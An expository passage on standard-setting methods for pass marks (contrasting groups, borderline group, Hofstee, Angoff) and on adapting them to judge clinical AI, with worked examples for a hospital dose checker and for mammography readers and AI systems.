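Supervisors may find it easier to say whether a colleague is competent than to guess how an imaginary person would answer a question. In the contrasting-groups method, qualified judges sort real people into competent and not competent, without knowing their test scores. The organisers then calculate the share of people at each score whom the judges considered competent. This share normally rises with the score, and the organisers set the pass mark at the score where the share becomes high enough.

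The required share depends on how the hospital weighs false passes against false fails. If a false pass is w times as harmful as a false fail, the share should be w/(w + 1), which gives Zieky and Perie's figures of 67% when w is 2 and 75% when w is 3. The hospital set w at 20, so its share is just over 95%, which matches the 5% limit on its doubt about the AI.

Suppose several hospitals pool their staff, and judges assess 100 pharmacists who have taken the same test.

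| Score | Judged competent | Judged not competent | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–84 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 85–89 | 13 | 12 | 52% |
| 90–94 | 19 | 6 | 76% |
| 95–100 | 24 | 1 | 96% |

The pass mark would be 85 if a false pass and a false fail were counted as equally harmful, 90 if a false pass were counted as three times as harmful, and 95 if it were counted as 20 times as harmful. A mark of 85 would pass 19 pharmacists judged not competent and fail 5 judged competent. A mark of 95 would pass only 1 pharmacist judged not competent but fail 37 judged competent. No other method in common use lets a panel estimate both kinds of mistake, which is why Zieky and Perie prefer this one when the judgements are available.

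With small groups, the share may jump up and down from one score to the next, so organisers fit a smooth curve. They should choose the smoothing method in advance, because the choice can shift the mark. Zieky and Perie suggest aiming for at least 100 people in each group.

The borderline-group method needs fewer people. Judges pick out test takers whose skills are neither quite adequate nor really inadequate, and the pass mark is the median score of this group. If seven borderline pharmacists score 84, 86, 88, 89, 90, 91 and 97, the pass mark is 89. The median is safer than the mean because someone who scores 97 probably wasn't borderline. If the scores vary widely, the judges may be using different standards or judging something the test doesn't measure.

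That last problem affects both methods. A ward manager asked to name the weaker dose checkers may instead name people who are often late or slow to answer the phone. Keeping the judgements on file is also awkward, because a hospital that has formally recorded that some of its pharmacists are not competent would find it hard to justify leaving them on the ward while it finishes choosing software.

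Zieky and Perie describe a variant, the Body of Work method, that would avoid this. Judges read everything a candidate produced in the test, without seeing the score, and assign the whole set a performance level. The hospital could remove the names from each pharmacist's checks and ask the panel which sets were good enough for the ward. Members would then judge actual work without having to label a colleague.

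### Hofstee's compromise

A panel can settle on a mark that looks sensible until someone applies it and 80% of the staff fail. In the early 1980s, the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a method that takes account of failure rates from the start. Each panel member gives four numbers:

- the lowest mark they could accept, even if everyone failed
- the highest mark they could accept, even if everyone passed
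- the lowest acceptable failure rate
- the highest acceptable failure rate

The organisers average the members' answers. On a graph of failure rate against pass mark, they draw a straight line from the point with the lowest mark and highest failure rate to the point with the highest mark and lowest failure rate. They then plot the share of real candidates who would fail at each mark. The pass mark is where this curve crosses the line.

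Suppose the panel sets limits of 80% and 95% for the pass mark, and 5% and 40% for the failure rate. At a pass mark of m%, the failure rate on the line is 40 − 35 × (m − 80)/15 percent.

| Pass mark | Pharmacists who would fail | Failure rate on the panel's line |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 40% |
| 85% | 8% | 28% |
| 89% | 19% | 19% |
| 93% | 45% | 10% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% |

The curve and the line meet at a mark of 89%, which 19% of the pharmacists would fail. If only 2% of the pharmacists failed even at a mark of 95%, the curve and the line would never meet, and the panel would have to reconsider its limits or use another method.

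Hofstee's method is quick, and *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* mentions it as a fallback when an Angoff mark fails a reality check. But it is partly norm-referenced, so a weaker group of candidates will get a lower pass mark. The limits on failure may also reflect staffing needs rather than the risk to patients from overdoses. A panel that knows the hospital is short of pharmacists will be reluctant to accept a failure rate of 40%.

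The methods can also produce different pass marks. For a test of sterile technique, *Applying the Bookmark method to medical education* (2013) reports an Angoff mark of 62%, which 64% of medical trainees passed, and a Hofstee mark of 71%, which 46% passed. The Bookmark method put the mark for "competent" trainees at 83.6%.

### Adapting the methods to an AI

No published study appears to have used a standard-setting panel to set the error rate an AI must meet before deployment, although panels have set pass marks for radiologists who read mammograms. People who test AI have mostly borrowed marks from human exams or derived them in other ways.

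Borrowing a pass mark from an existing exam is risky even when the exam is relevant, because a mark applies only to the items for which a panel set it. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) compares language models with the 70% mark commonly used for one set of American certification exams, and treats reaching it as a sign that a model performs about as well as a minimally qualified person. The paper also uses a second set of exams, whose organisers adjust the mark to the difficulty of each version. If the hospital replaces its test cases with harder ones, it needs a new mark.

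The closest precedent for a purpose-built pass mark is *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria that a good answer should meet. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored the answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, so the researchers set the threshold at 10. An AI's answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria earns no credit.

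Zheng and colleagues cite the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods as models for this, but they did not sort the physicians by competence or identify the borderline ones. Their threshold is the average of all the answers, and at least half of the physicians' answers fell below it, since the median was 9. The threshold would be hard to interpret as a minimum for clinical work, and Zheng and colleagues say that their score is not a pass/fail rule for deployment.

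Other proposals base the pass mark on the consequences of error. *Paper to Pixels*, a study of software that scores tests for a neurological condition, summarises a framework by Cabitza and colleagues in which the minimum acceptable accuracy would depend on how critical the task is, how well people do it and how much error is accepted in clinical practice.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates how much users would rely on an AI's advice to estimate how accurate the AI must be to meet a target error rate. To keep errors below 10%, the AI had to be 89% accurate for novices doing complex tasks but only 81% accurate for experienced clinicians doing simple ones. These figures are illustrative because the data on reliance came from outside nursing, but they suggest that a panel should know who will read the AI's alerts before setting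 a pass mark.

#### Keep the borderline practitioner human

To use the Angoff method for the dose checker, the panel treats each test prescription as an item and estimates how a borderline pharmacist, one who is only just good enough, would do on it. Members have met such pharmacists and know what happened when those pharmacists worked on a ward. They should not try to imagine a "borderline AI", because they have no comparable experience of software and this year's barely adequate system may have little in common with next year's.

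The other methods need a distribution of people's scores. Thirty language models are not a population of candidates in the way 30 pharmacists are, because several may be versions of the same product and anyone can add more. If the hospital used AI scores in Hofstee's method, a vendor could lower the pass mark by entering a few very weak systems. The failure rate would rise at every possible mark, so the curve would cross the panel's line at a lower mark. The items in the Bookmark booklet must also be ordered by their difficulty for people, or the order would not help members judge a borderline pharmacist.

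With only ten pharmacists, the hospital can't draw Bookmark curves or form contrasting groups by itself. It could reasonably use the Angoff method, show the panel the pharmacists' results after the first round, and check the resulting pass mark against the panel's judgment of a few anonymous sets of real work.

Human pass marks are sometimes lowered to allow for measurement error, but an AI's should not be. Kassab and colleagues subtracted one standard error of measurement from their lecturers' mark of 69.1% before applying it to students. On their figures that is about 4.5 points (15.0 × √(1 − 0.91)), which lowers the mark to roughly 64.6%. This gives students the benefit of the doubt. Doing the same for an AI would give that benefit to the vendor. Because the hospital has judged a false pass to be 20 times as harmful as a false fail, any adjustment for doubt should raise the mark.

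### How an AI can pass while failing easy cases

An Angoff mark is a single total, so a candidate can make up for errors on some cases by doing well on others. This is usually tolerable with people because they tend to find the same things hard, so someone who does well on hard cases will rarely do badly on easy ones. In the Bookmark example, a pharmacist with a 42% chance of dosing correctly for failing kidneys had a 94% chance of catching the morphine overdose.

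An AI need not follow that order. Stone's exam candidates found dose calculations hard, but ordinary software does arithmetic easily. The same software might misread a smudged decimal point that any pharmacist would query. Suppose the hospital's test has 100 prescriptions, and the panel's estimates add up to a pass mark of 80.

| Kind of prescription | Cases | Borderline pharmacist's expected score | AI's score |
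|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose from a badly written decimal point | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Routine safe dose | 40 | 38 | 39 |
| Dose that depends on kidney function | 30 | 22 | 29 |
| Rare interaction | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 92 |

The AI beats the mark by 12 points, yet it misses three out of ten overdoses that any borderline pharmacist would catch. If the hospital looks only at the total, it will replace a checker that reliably stops the most dangerous errors with one that doesn't. More expert panel members or better estimates would not help, because the panel's estimates in this example are exactly right and the total still doesn't show which errors the AI misses.

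Even a severity-weighted total has this weakness, so the more direct remedy is to set a separate minimum for critical cases, which the AI must meet as well as the pass mark for the total. Testing specialists call scoring by a single total "compensatory" and scoring with separate minimums "conjunctive". Zieky and Perie give the example of a test of English as a foreign language, where compensation makes no sense because reading well doesn't make up for being unable to speak.

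### What separate minimums cost

American dental licensing exams have used both rules. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) analysed a year of practical exams in which candidates lost a point for most mistakes but failed automatically for a critical one. Leaving a cavity slightly the wrong shape for its filling was an ordinary mistake, while drilling so deep that the tooth needed a crown was critical.

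Three of the exams included both ordinary and critical errors. Candidates failed 31 of the 711 procedures in these exams, 22 of them only because of a critical error. With a single total, those 22 would have passed. In one exam, on tooth-coloured fillings, all 11 failures came from critical errors alone, and the number of ordinary errors a candidate made was almost unrelated to the number of critical ones (a correlation of 0.06). So scoring by a single total can let dangerous errors through even when all the candidates are human.

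But the examiners often disagreed about whether a critical error had occurred. Three of them normally scored each piece of work, and an error counted only if at least two noted it. In these three exams they noted 111 critical errors, but only 34 were noted by at least two examiners. If one examiner had been enough, far more candidates would have failed, many of them perhaps unjustly. A hospital that rejects an AI over a single missed overdose should likewise have a second scorer confirm the miss.

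An acceptable AI can also fail by chance, because a minimum score for critical cases is based on fewer cases than the total score. Suppose the hospital would accept an AI that misses 1 in 1,000 critical overdoses but not one that misses 1 in 50. The table shows how often three possible rules would give the wrong verdict.

| Rule for critical cases | Good AI (misses 1 in 1,000) fails | Bad AI (misses 1 in 50) passes |
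|---|---|---|
| No misses in 100 cases | 10% | 13% |
| No misses in 300 cases | 26% | 0.2% |
| At most one miss in 300 cases | 4% | 2% |

Requiring a perfect score on 100 cases still passes about one bad AI in eight. Requiring a perfect score on 300 cases stops nearly all the bad ones but also rejects a quarter of the good ones. Allowing one miss in 300 passes fewer bad AIs and rejects fewer good ones than the 100-case rule, but it means telling patients that the hospital accepted a system it had seen miss an overdose.

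The choice between the two 300-case rules again depends on the weights. If good and bad systems are equally likely, the rule that allows no misses leads to less expected harm when a false pass is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false fail. The hospital puts this ratio at 20, so it should allow no misses and accept that it will reject some good systems.

Each extra minimum increases the number of false fails. If a good AI has a 5% chance of failing each of five minimums by bad luck, and the results are independent, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The panel therefore has to limit what it calls critical. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl warn that subject experts feel strongly about their fields and may overemphasise very small parts of them. In the dental programme's root canal exam, the organisers had declared every error critical, and candidates failed 20% of procedures,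 compared with 4% in the other three exams. Root canals may be harder, but failing candidates for any error treats clumsy dentists the same as dangerous ones.

Panel members can choose critical cases by importance rather than difficulty. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) argue in *Angoff anchor statements* that judges should consider the importance of every item and estimate the "minimum acceptable performance by every candidate", not how well a weaker subgroup would do. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried out a method of this kind in *Standard setting anchor statements*. Two groups of judges, 15 people in all, set pass marks for two 100-question tests by importance and by the Angoff method.

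For the dose checker, a case should count as critical if a miss could kill or permanently injure a patient and the panel agrees that any borderline pharmacist would catch it. Some dangerous cases will meet only the first condition, such as a lethal interaction that half the pharmacists miss. The hospital may still want a minimum for those cases, but it should justify that minimum by the harm to patients. The human baseline would not support it, since the hospital's own staff can't catch those cases reliably.

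## How radiologists set pass marks for reading mammograms

In 2010 a panel of American specialists proposed pass marks for physicians who read screening mammograms, which are X-rays taken to look for early breast cancer. The panel followed an Angoff procedure but judged error rates in real work instead of answers to exam questions, so its study is the closest precedent for what the hospital wants to do. An AI that reads mammograms has the same kinds of error rate, so the marks can be tried on it too.

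### Ten experts and 100 imaginary physicians

Ten expert radiologists each imagined 100 physicians who read mammograms, then set limits for minimally acceptable performance on six measures. They knew that a physician outside the limits would be advised to consider more training. After each round of scoring, the organisers showed them the mean, median, mode and range of the group's answers. Later the organisers added national data on radiologists' actual performance, and the experts rescored until they agreed.

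| Measure | Meaning | Considered for training if |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the physician recalls for more tests | Below 75% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the physician clears | Below 88% or above 95% |
| Recall rate | Share of all women recalled | Below 5% or above 12% |
| Yield of recalls | Share of recalled women who have cancer | Below 3% or above 8% |
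| Yield of biopsy advice | Share of women advised to have a biopsy who have cancer | Below 20% or above 40% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 readings | Below 2.5 |

This spares panel members from guessing how a borderline person would do on hundreds of separate items, a task judges do badly. It also makes the value judgement hard to overlook. An expert who answers "75%" accepts that a physician may miss one cancer in four before anyone suggests a training course. The hospital's panel could make the same kind of choice by stating how many of 100 dangerous doses a borderline pharmacist may miss.

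The marks for sensitivity and cancer detection would each have put 18% to 28% of physicians outside the acceptable range, and the other four marks would each have put 34% to 49% outside it. In a simulation, bringing all of these physicians into the acceptable range led to 14 more cancers found and 880 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women screened. This is a best case because it assumes training works for everyone who gets it.

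### Why recalling too few women counts against a physician

Four of the six measures have both an upper and a lower limit, so a physician can fail by having too few false alarms. Carney, Parikh and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic Mammography*, explain that early cancers can look like harmless changes, so a physician who finds them will also raise some false alarms, and one who raises hardly any is probably missing cancers. Sensitivity and cancer detection have no upper limit because a physician cannot find too many cancers.

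The upper limits are therefore an indirect way to detect misses. Many American practices need an indirect method because a woman whose cancer they missed may be diagnosed elsewhere, and few practices can check their records against a cancer registry.

*Criteria for Identifying Radiologists with Acceptable Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2015) covers 350 radiologists whose records researchers had linked to registries. Of the 44 with a specificity above 95%, half had a sensitivity of at least 75%. Radiologists above this upper limit on specificity are weaker than average as a group, but the limit wrongly flags half of them. It is worth using only where nobody can count missed cancers directly.

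### Different marks for different work

The 2013 panel extended the method to diagnostic mammograms, which physicians use to investigate an abnormal screening result or a breast lump. Its 11 members, seven of whom had taken part in the 2010 exercise, set separate pass marks for each use.

| Considered for training if | After abnormal screening | For a breast lump |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 85% |
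| Specificity | Below 80% or above 95% | Below 83% or above 95% |
| Share of readings called abnormal | Below 8% or above 25% | Below 10% or above 25% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 readings | Below 20 | Below 40 |

The marks for cancers found are 8 times the screening mark for following up screening results and 16 times for investigating lumps, mostly because these women are far more likely to have cancer. Depending on the measure, the panel's marks would affect 16% to 34% of physicians who follow up screening results and 21% to 42% of those who investigate lumps. Carney and colleagues expected only a small share of these physicians to need training after a review of their whole record.

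The predicted gain in cancers found was larger than for screening. Per 100,000 women examined after an abnormal screening, the simulation predicted 86 more cancers found and 1,067 fewer false alarms. Per 100,000 women examined for a lump, it predicted 335 more cancers found and 634 fewer false alarms. To simulate successful training, the researchers replaced each poor result with that of a randomly chosen physician in the acceptable range. The figures therefore show how much harm the weaker physicians' errors do, but they are not evidence that training would correct those errors.

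### A better reader who fails

Miglioretti, who worked on all three studies, told Yee (2015), in *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, that some comments on the first paper had criticized the 2010 panel for judging each measure separately. A high recall rate, for example, might be fine in a radiologist who finds many cancers. The published criticism includes *Limitations of minimally acceptable interpretive performance criteria for screening mammography*, a letter to the journal Radiology by Doyle, Onysko and colleagues (2011). The 2015 study cites this letter for the trade-off between recalling women and detecting cancer.

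Under these limits, a better reader could fail while a worse one passed. Suppose Reader A finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls 6% of them, while Reader B finds 4 and recalls 10%. Reader A finds more cancers with fewer recalls, but fails because 10% of those recalls turn out to be cancer, which is above the 8% limit. Reader B passes. Anyone who found more than 9.6 cancers per 1,000 women had to exceed either the 12% limit on recalls or the 8% limit on the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer (12% × 8% = 0.96%).

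The 2015 revision addressed the criticism by setting pass marks for combinations of measures. A physician whose sensitivity is at least 80% now needs a specificity of only 85%, with no upper limit. If sensitivity is between 75% and 80%, specificity must be between 88% and 97%. Practices that can't count the cancers they miss use a second set of marks.

| Cancers found per 1,000 | Acceptable recall rate | Acceptable yield of recalls |
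|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3–20% | Any |
| 4 to 6 | 3–15% | At least 3% |
| 2.5 to 4 | 5–12% | 3–8% |

Reader A passes under the new marks. The share of radiologists with acceptable sensitivity and specificity rose from 51% to 69%, and the share who met the second set rose from 40% to 62%. The old figures also show that more radiologists fail as separate marks are added. In the 2015 data, 60% of radiologists failed at least one mark when judged on only three of the 2010 marks.

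Every change the experts made lowered the bar for passing, and they could see live figures for how many radiologists would pass as they made them. Seeing those figures could tempt a panel to stop once the failure rate seems acceptable. However, the experts did not change the minimums of 75% sensitivity and 2.5 cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms, so the changes did not help the physicians who miss the most cancers to pass.

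The contradiction also occurs at the bottom of the recall range. A physician who finds 3.5 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls 4% of the women fails for recalling too few, while one who finds 3 and recalls 8% passes. No patient should prefer the second physician, though it may be worth asking the first whether more recalls would find more cancers.

All six experts on the 2015 panel had served on the earlier panels, and five had been presidents of national breast societies. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a panel of new experts would choose similar pass marks.

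#### A few cancers a year

Another difficulty is that an individual physician sees very few cancers. Yee reports that American rules require only 480 readings a year. At five cancers per 1,000 women, a physician who read that many would see about two cancers a year. Even the 2015 study, which pooled five years of data, included radiologists whose readings covered as few as ten cancers.

When sensitivity is measured on only ten cancers, a physician whose true sensitivity is 85% has an 18% chance of scoring below a 75% cut-off, and one whose true sensitivity is 65% has a 26% chance of scoring above it. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (2014) raises this problem with absolute cut-offs, and Miglioretti and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for it. The problem is smaller for an AI, because one system can read every mammogram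 in a large archive.

### Google's AI against the marks

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and the researchers compared the AI mainly with the first reader. The figures below compare both readers with the 2010 marks. The yields are calculated from the other figures.

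| Measure | Acceptable in 2010 | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 75% | 54.1% (fails) | 43.7% (fails) |
| Specificity | 88–95% | 94.3% | 95.2% (fails) |
| Recall rate | 5–12% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Yield of recalls | 3–8% | 14% (fails) | 14% (fails) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | At least 2.5 | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The AI fails two marks and the human reader three. Under the 2015 revision, both fail on sensitivity but pass the set of marks for practices that can't count the cancers they miss. The way the researchers counted cancers mostly explains these failures, so they aren't good evidence that British screening readers are incompetent.

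The American marks count a cancer if a doctor diagnoses it within a year of the mammogram and before the next screening. The British study followed women for 39 months, long enough to include their next screening. Of its 2,001 cancers, 876 were found at the original screening, 336 between screenings, and 789 at the next screening. Some of those 789 may have been invisible or not yet present in the mammograms that the AI and the human reader examined.

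The AI recalled 91.3% of the women in the first group but only about 25% of those in each of the other two. Counting only the first group would overstate its sensitivity, because that leaves out every cancer the service missed. A fair one-year figure would also include the cancers that emerged in the first year. If the AI caught a quarter of those, its sensitivity would be at least 80% as long as no more than 180 of the 336 cancers emerged that early. That seems likely, since the 336 had about three years to appear. The AI would then pass the 2015 marks for sensitivity and specificity.

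The AI's rate of 9.33 cancers per 1,000 is also hard to interpret because it includes women whom the AI would have recalled years before their diagnosis. Nobody knows whether further tests would have found anything at that point. The AI marked the precise spot in only 53.1% of the cancers it flagged that were later found at the next screening. Its rate falls to about 6.9 per 1,000 if we count only cancers that the services found at the time.

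### Which marks carry over

Even with the same follow-up, some of the marks would mean something different in another population. The cancer detection rate is the number of women with cancer per 1,000 multiplied by sensitivity, so it depends on how common cancer is. The table shows how one hypothetical reader, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 92%, would score in three populations.

| Women with cancer per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall rate | Yield of recalls | 2010 marks |
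|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.1% | 1.6% | Fails two |
| 5 | 4.0 | 8.4% | 4.8% | Passes |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.7% | 9.2% | Fails one |

The first row uses figures from *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, in which Kwon, Chang and colleagues studied 89,555 South Korean women with an average age of 43.5. They counted only 143 cancers within a year, or 1.6 per 1,000. Radiologists and an AI each found 1.1 per 1,000. Even a reader who found every cancer would have fallen short of the pass mark of 2.5 per 1,000. A reader could miss two thirds of the cancers in a population with 8 per 1,000 and still pass.

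Specificity carries over best from one population to another, though the mix of patients affects it too. Sensitivity carries over if the follow-up is the same and the cancers are about equally hard to see. The recall rate changes little in the table because nearly all recalls in screening are false alarms. The detection rate and the yield of recalls need new marks for each population. Likewise, if a hospital requires the dose checker to catch 10 dangerous doses per 1,000 prescriptions, the checker cannot pass in a ward where only 8 per 1,000 are dangerous.

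The upper limits work poorly for judging AI. *The AI-STREAM Study*, from South Korea, reports that an AI reading alone found 5.21 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 6.25% of the women. The AI fails the 2010 marks because 8.3% of its recalls were correct, which is slightly above the upper limit.

A randomised trial in Sweden provides a stronger example. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives its interim results. Radiologists with AI support recalled 2.2% of women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, while ordinary double reading recalled 2.0% and found 5.1 per 1,000. Both recall rates are below even the 2015 minimum of 3%, which the panel meant as a warning of missed cancers. But in the full trial of 105,934 women, reported in HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*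 (2026), cancers that emerged between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. These results are for whole teams, whereas the panel set its marks for individuals. Still, a tester who can count an AI's misses has no reason to penalise it for raising few false alarms.

An AI that passes at one hospital may not pass at another nearby. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system silently at two London services, using cutoffs chosen from images several years old. It recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. With new cutoffs, its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The type of X-ray machine seems to have contributed to the high rates. In the main study, the AI recalled 10.9% of women on a newer model and 6.3% on an older one from the same maker. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably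 across mammography devices*, tested a commercial AI on three devices in a Swiss programme and also found large differences. Testers should therefore record the cutoff and the machine along with the result.

### A mark for training is not a licence to work alone

The panels chose their marks for people who were already licensed to read mammograms. A physician who falls outside them gets a review and perhaps a course, and Yee quotes Miglioretti as calling the result "a place to start a discussion". Passing means only that the practice doesn't need to start that discussion. Because the consequences are so mild, a panel can set marks that affect up to half the profession, which would be absurd for a licence. For an AI, passing would be the reason to let it read mammograms, and a false pass could affect every woman in the programme.

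These marks are also minimums, and most physicians do better. In the 2013 data, the median sensitivity after an abnormal screening result was 90%, against a mark of 80%. An AI that barely met the mark would miss twice as many cancers as the median radiologist. That might be tolerable for a while in one physician who is about to get more training, but not in a system that replaces the whole department.

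The marks also leave out the colleagues who correct a reader's mistakes. Google's AI alone recalled 6.5% of women, but the British services recalled only 4.0% once their readers had settled their disagreements, a difference of about 2,500 women in every 100,000. Kelly and colleagues instead simulated the AI as a replacement for the second reader, with people still settling disagreements. The human and AI together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Total reading time fell by 32%, although the number of readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60%. Those are good results for an AI with a human partner, provided the two don't miss the same cases. An AI that reads alone should have to match the whole team's results for both cancers found and women recalled.

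## Handle disagreement among panel members

The mammography panels rescored until their members agreed. The hospital's panel may not agree, and if it does, its members may have agreed for bad reasons. Their marks can differ because of measurement error, which arises when they picture different borderline pharmacists or make inconsistent estimates. Their marks can also differ because they disagree about how much harm is acceptable, which is not measurement error.

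### Where disagreement comes from

Panel instructions often let judges picture the borderline practitioner differently. Burr and colleagues found that published instructions ask judges to imagine someone minimally "acceptable", "competent", "proficient" or "qualified", while a group of British medical schools asked about "just safe" new doctors. A pharmacist who is just safe may be well short of proficient. Judges may also confuse "would" with "should", so that one member predicts what a borderline pharmacist would catch while another sets a requirement for what that pharmacist should catch. Their marks could be 10 points apart even if they agree on both the prediction and the requirement.

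Estimates can also be inconsistent, as when a member gives a borderline pharmacist a better chance on a hard case than on an easier one. One cause is the members' own knowledge. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 exam questions before rating them, and the judges gave significantly lower estimates for the questions they had got wrong. Burr and colleagues worry that specialists may make the opposite error and expect everyone to know the specialists' subject.

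Disagreement about harm should not affect an Angoff estimate, which is only a prediction. But a member who thinks the mark will be too lenient can raise it by imagining a better pharmacist. The hospital can make this harder by asking members separately how many of 100 such errors a borderline pharmacist would miss and how many misses they would accept from the AI. Data on real pharmacists can correct the first answer but not the second.

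### The standard error of the pass mark

The standard error of the pass mark estimates how much the panel's average would vary if the hospital repeated the exercise with different members. It is the spread of the members' marks (their standard deviation, s) divided by the square root of the number of members:

standard error = s / √n

If the marks set by ten panel members have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of their average is 1.9 points (6 / √10). If that average is 85%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80.7% to 89.3%.

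Panels have no true pass mark to find, so the standard error does not measure how far a panel is from one. The formula also cannot separate members' errors from differences in their values, because both widen the spread of their judgments.

A standard error of 1.9 points may be tolerable in a school exam, but it is large for a dose checker. With a pass mark of 97%, one standard error either way gives an allowed error rate between 1.1% and 4.9%.

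The formula assumes that members chose their marks independently, so the hospital should apply it only to marks set before any discussion. MacCann and Stanley (2004), in *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging in a modified-Angoff Standards Setting*, describe Australian panels whose members all settled on the same marks after talking. For such a panel, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if any other panel would have chosen the same marks.

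Even the figure from before discussion can be too low. MacCann and Stanley compared it with how much panels' marks varied over five years of state exams in English and mathematics, after adjusting for each year's difficulty. About 80,000 students took each exam, so their overall ability should have been stable. Panels set five marks in each subject, and for five of the ten, the actual variation was between a third and two thirds larger than the formula predicted. For the rest, it was about the same or smaller. One adjusted mark in mathematics ranged from 18.8 to 30 out of 100.

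### When the panel splits

Suppose five members set the mark at 70% and five at 90%. The average is 80%, with a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from 72.5% to 87.5%, which excludes both of the marks that members chose. With 20 members split in the same way, the standard error would fall to 2.3 points, but the hospital would only have a more precise estimate of a mark that no member wanted.

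Other averages don't help. The median is also 80%, and so is the mean after dropping the highest and lowest marks. An eleventh member who joined either side would move the median to 70% or 90%.

The hospital should find out why the panel split. If the lenient members expect nurses to catch most of the missed overdoses, and the strict ones don't, ward records may show which side is right. But if both sides expect the same number of overdoses and one side would accept them in return for quicker checking, they disagree about policy. If the hospital averages their marks, it makes that policy choice without anyone having to give a reason. A mark of 80% could still be a sensible compromise if the people who run the hospital choose it deliberately and can defend it.

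In the medical school study by Kassab and colleagues, seven of the ten lecturers set marks between 59% and 69%, and the other three set marks between 77% and 81%. The pass mark of 69.1% was the average of all ten lecturers' marks. Kassab and colleagues think the lecturers' different disciplines may explain some of the variation. The lecturers did not discuss the exam questions with one another, so the results don't show whether the three stricter lecturers had a better student in mind or wanted a higher standard.

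### Add members or add items?

Generalizability theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, measures how much of the variation in a panel's estimates comes from each source. A hospital can use it to decide whether more members or more test cases would make the pass mark more stable. In a study by Kassab and colleagues, lecturers each rated 120 questions, giving 1,200 estimates in total. The estimates varied as follows:

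| Source of variation | What it would mean for the dose checker | Variance (squared percentage points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One member expects more of the borderline pharmacist on every case | 52.6 | 16% |
| Items | The whole panel finds one case harder than another | 58.9 | 18% |
| Members and items combined | One member finds a case easy that the others find hard, or estimates carelessly | 209.5 | 65% |

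The largest source hardly affects the pass mark, because it averages out over 1,200 estimates. Differences in strictness average out over only ten people:

standard error = √(52.6/10 + 209.5/1,200) = √(5.26 + 0.17) = 2.33 points

Doubling the number of lecturers would reduce this to 1.65 points, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it only to 2.31.

The calculation leaves out the variation among questions because it assumes that some really are harder than others. *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Clauser, Kane and Clauser, 2019) shows that this assumption is safe only to the extent that the panel's average estimates match the questions' real difficulty. If they don't match, a different set of questions could have produced a different pass mark. With 120 questions this matters little, since counting all the variation among questions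 as error would raise the standard error only to 2.4. With 10 questions, as when a hospital sets a separate minimum for a few critical overdoses, it would raise the standard error from 2.7 to 3.6, and adding questions would then help about as much as adding panel members.

The theory can also separate variation between occasions or between whole panels, but only if the data cover more than one occasion or panel. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, studied six exercises that each used three panels. In four of the six, differences between panels made up a large part of the error. They conclude that the variation within a single panel is only a lower bound on how much results would vary if the exercise were repeated.

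The hospital could roughly estimate this by dividing the panel members into two teams that train, discuss and decide separately. The standard error of the teams' average is half the gap between their marks, so marks of 84% and 90% would give an average of 87% with a standard error of 3 points. An estimate from only two teams is crude, but it includes the effects of discussion, which the usual formula can't.

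### What each remedy does

Some remedies change members' minds, and others change only the way the hospital combines their marks.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | Independence | Influence of senior members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Different pictures of the borderline practitioner | Weakened if members discuss practice cases | Can grow if a senior member supplies the picture |
| Private feedback on a member's own inconsistencies | Inconsistent estimates | Kept | Unchanged |
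| Discussion in rounds | Misunderstandings, but also honest disagreement | Lost after the first round | Grows most |
| Real performance data | Unrealistic estimates | Weakened, because everyone moves towards the same figures | Can shrink, because a junior member can cite the data |
| Median | The effect of extreme marks | Kept | Limits the weight of a senior member's mark, but not of their arguments |
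| Dropping outliers | The effect of extreme marks | Kept | Grows if a senior member decides who is an outlier |
| Reporting a range | Nothing, but it keeps the disagreement visible | Kept | Shrinks, because nobody has to win the argument |

Training is worth doing but may not be enough. Kassab and colleagues' lecturers had two one-hour sessions, including practice on five questions, and their marks were still 22 points apart. Feedback can reduce inconsistency. In the doctoral thesis *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (2013), telling judges which of their ratings did not fit their own idea of the borderline candidate helped about as much as adding two judges.

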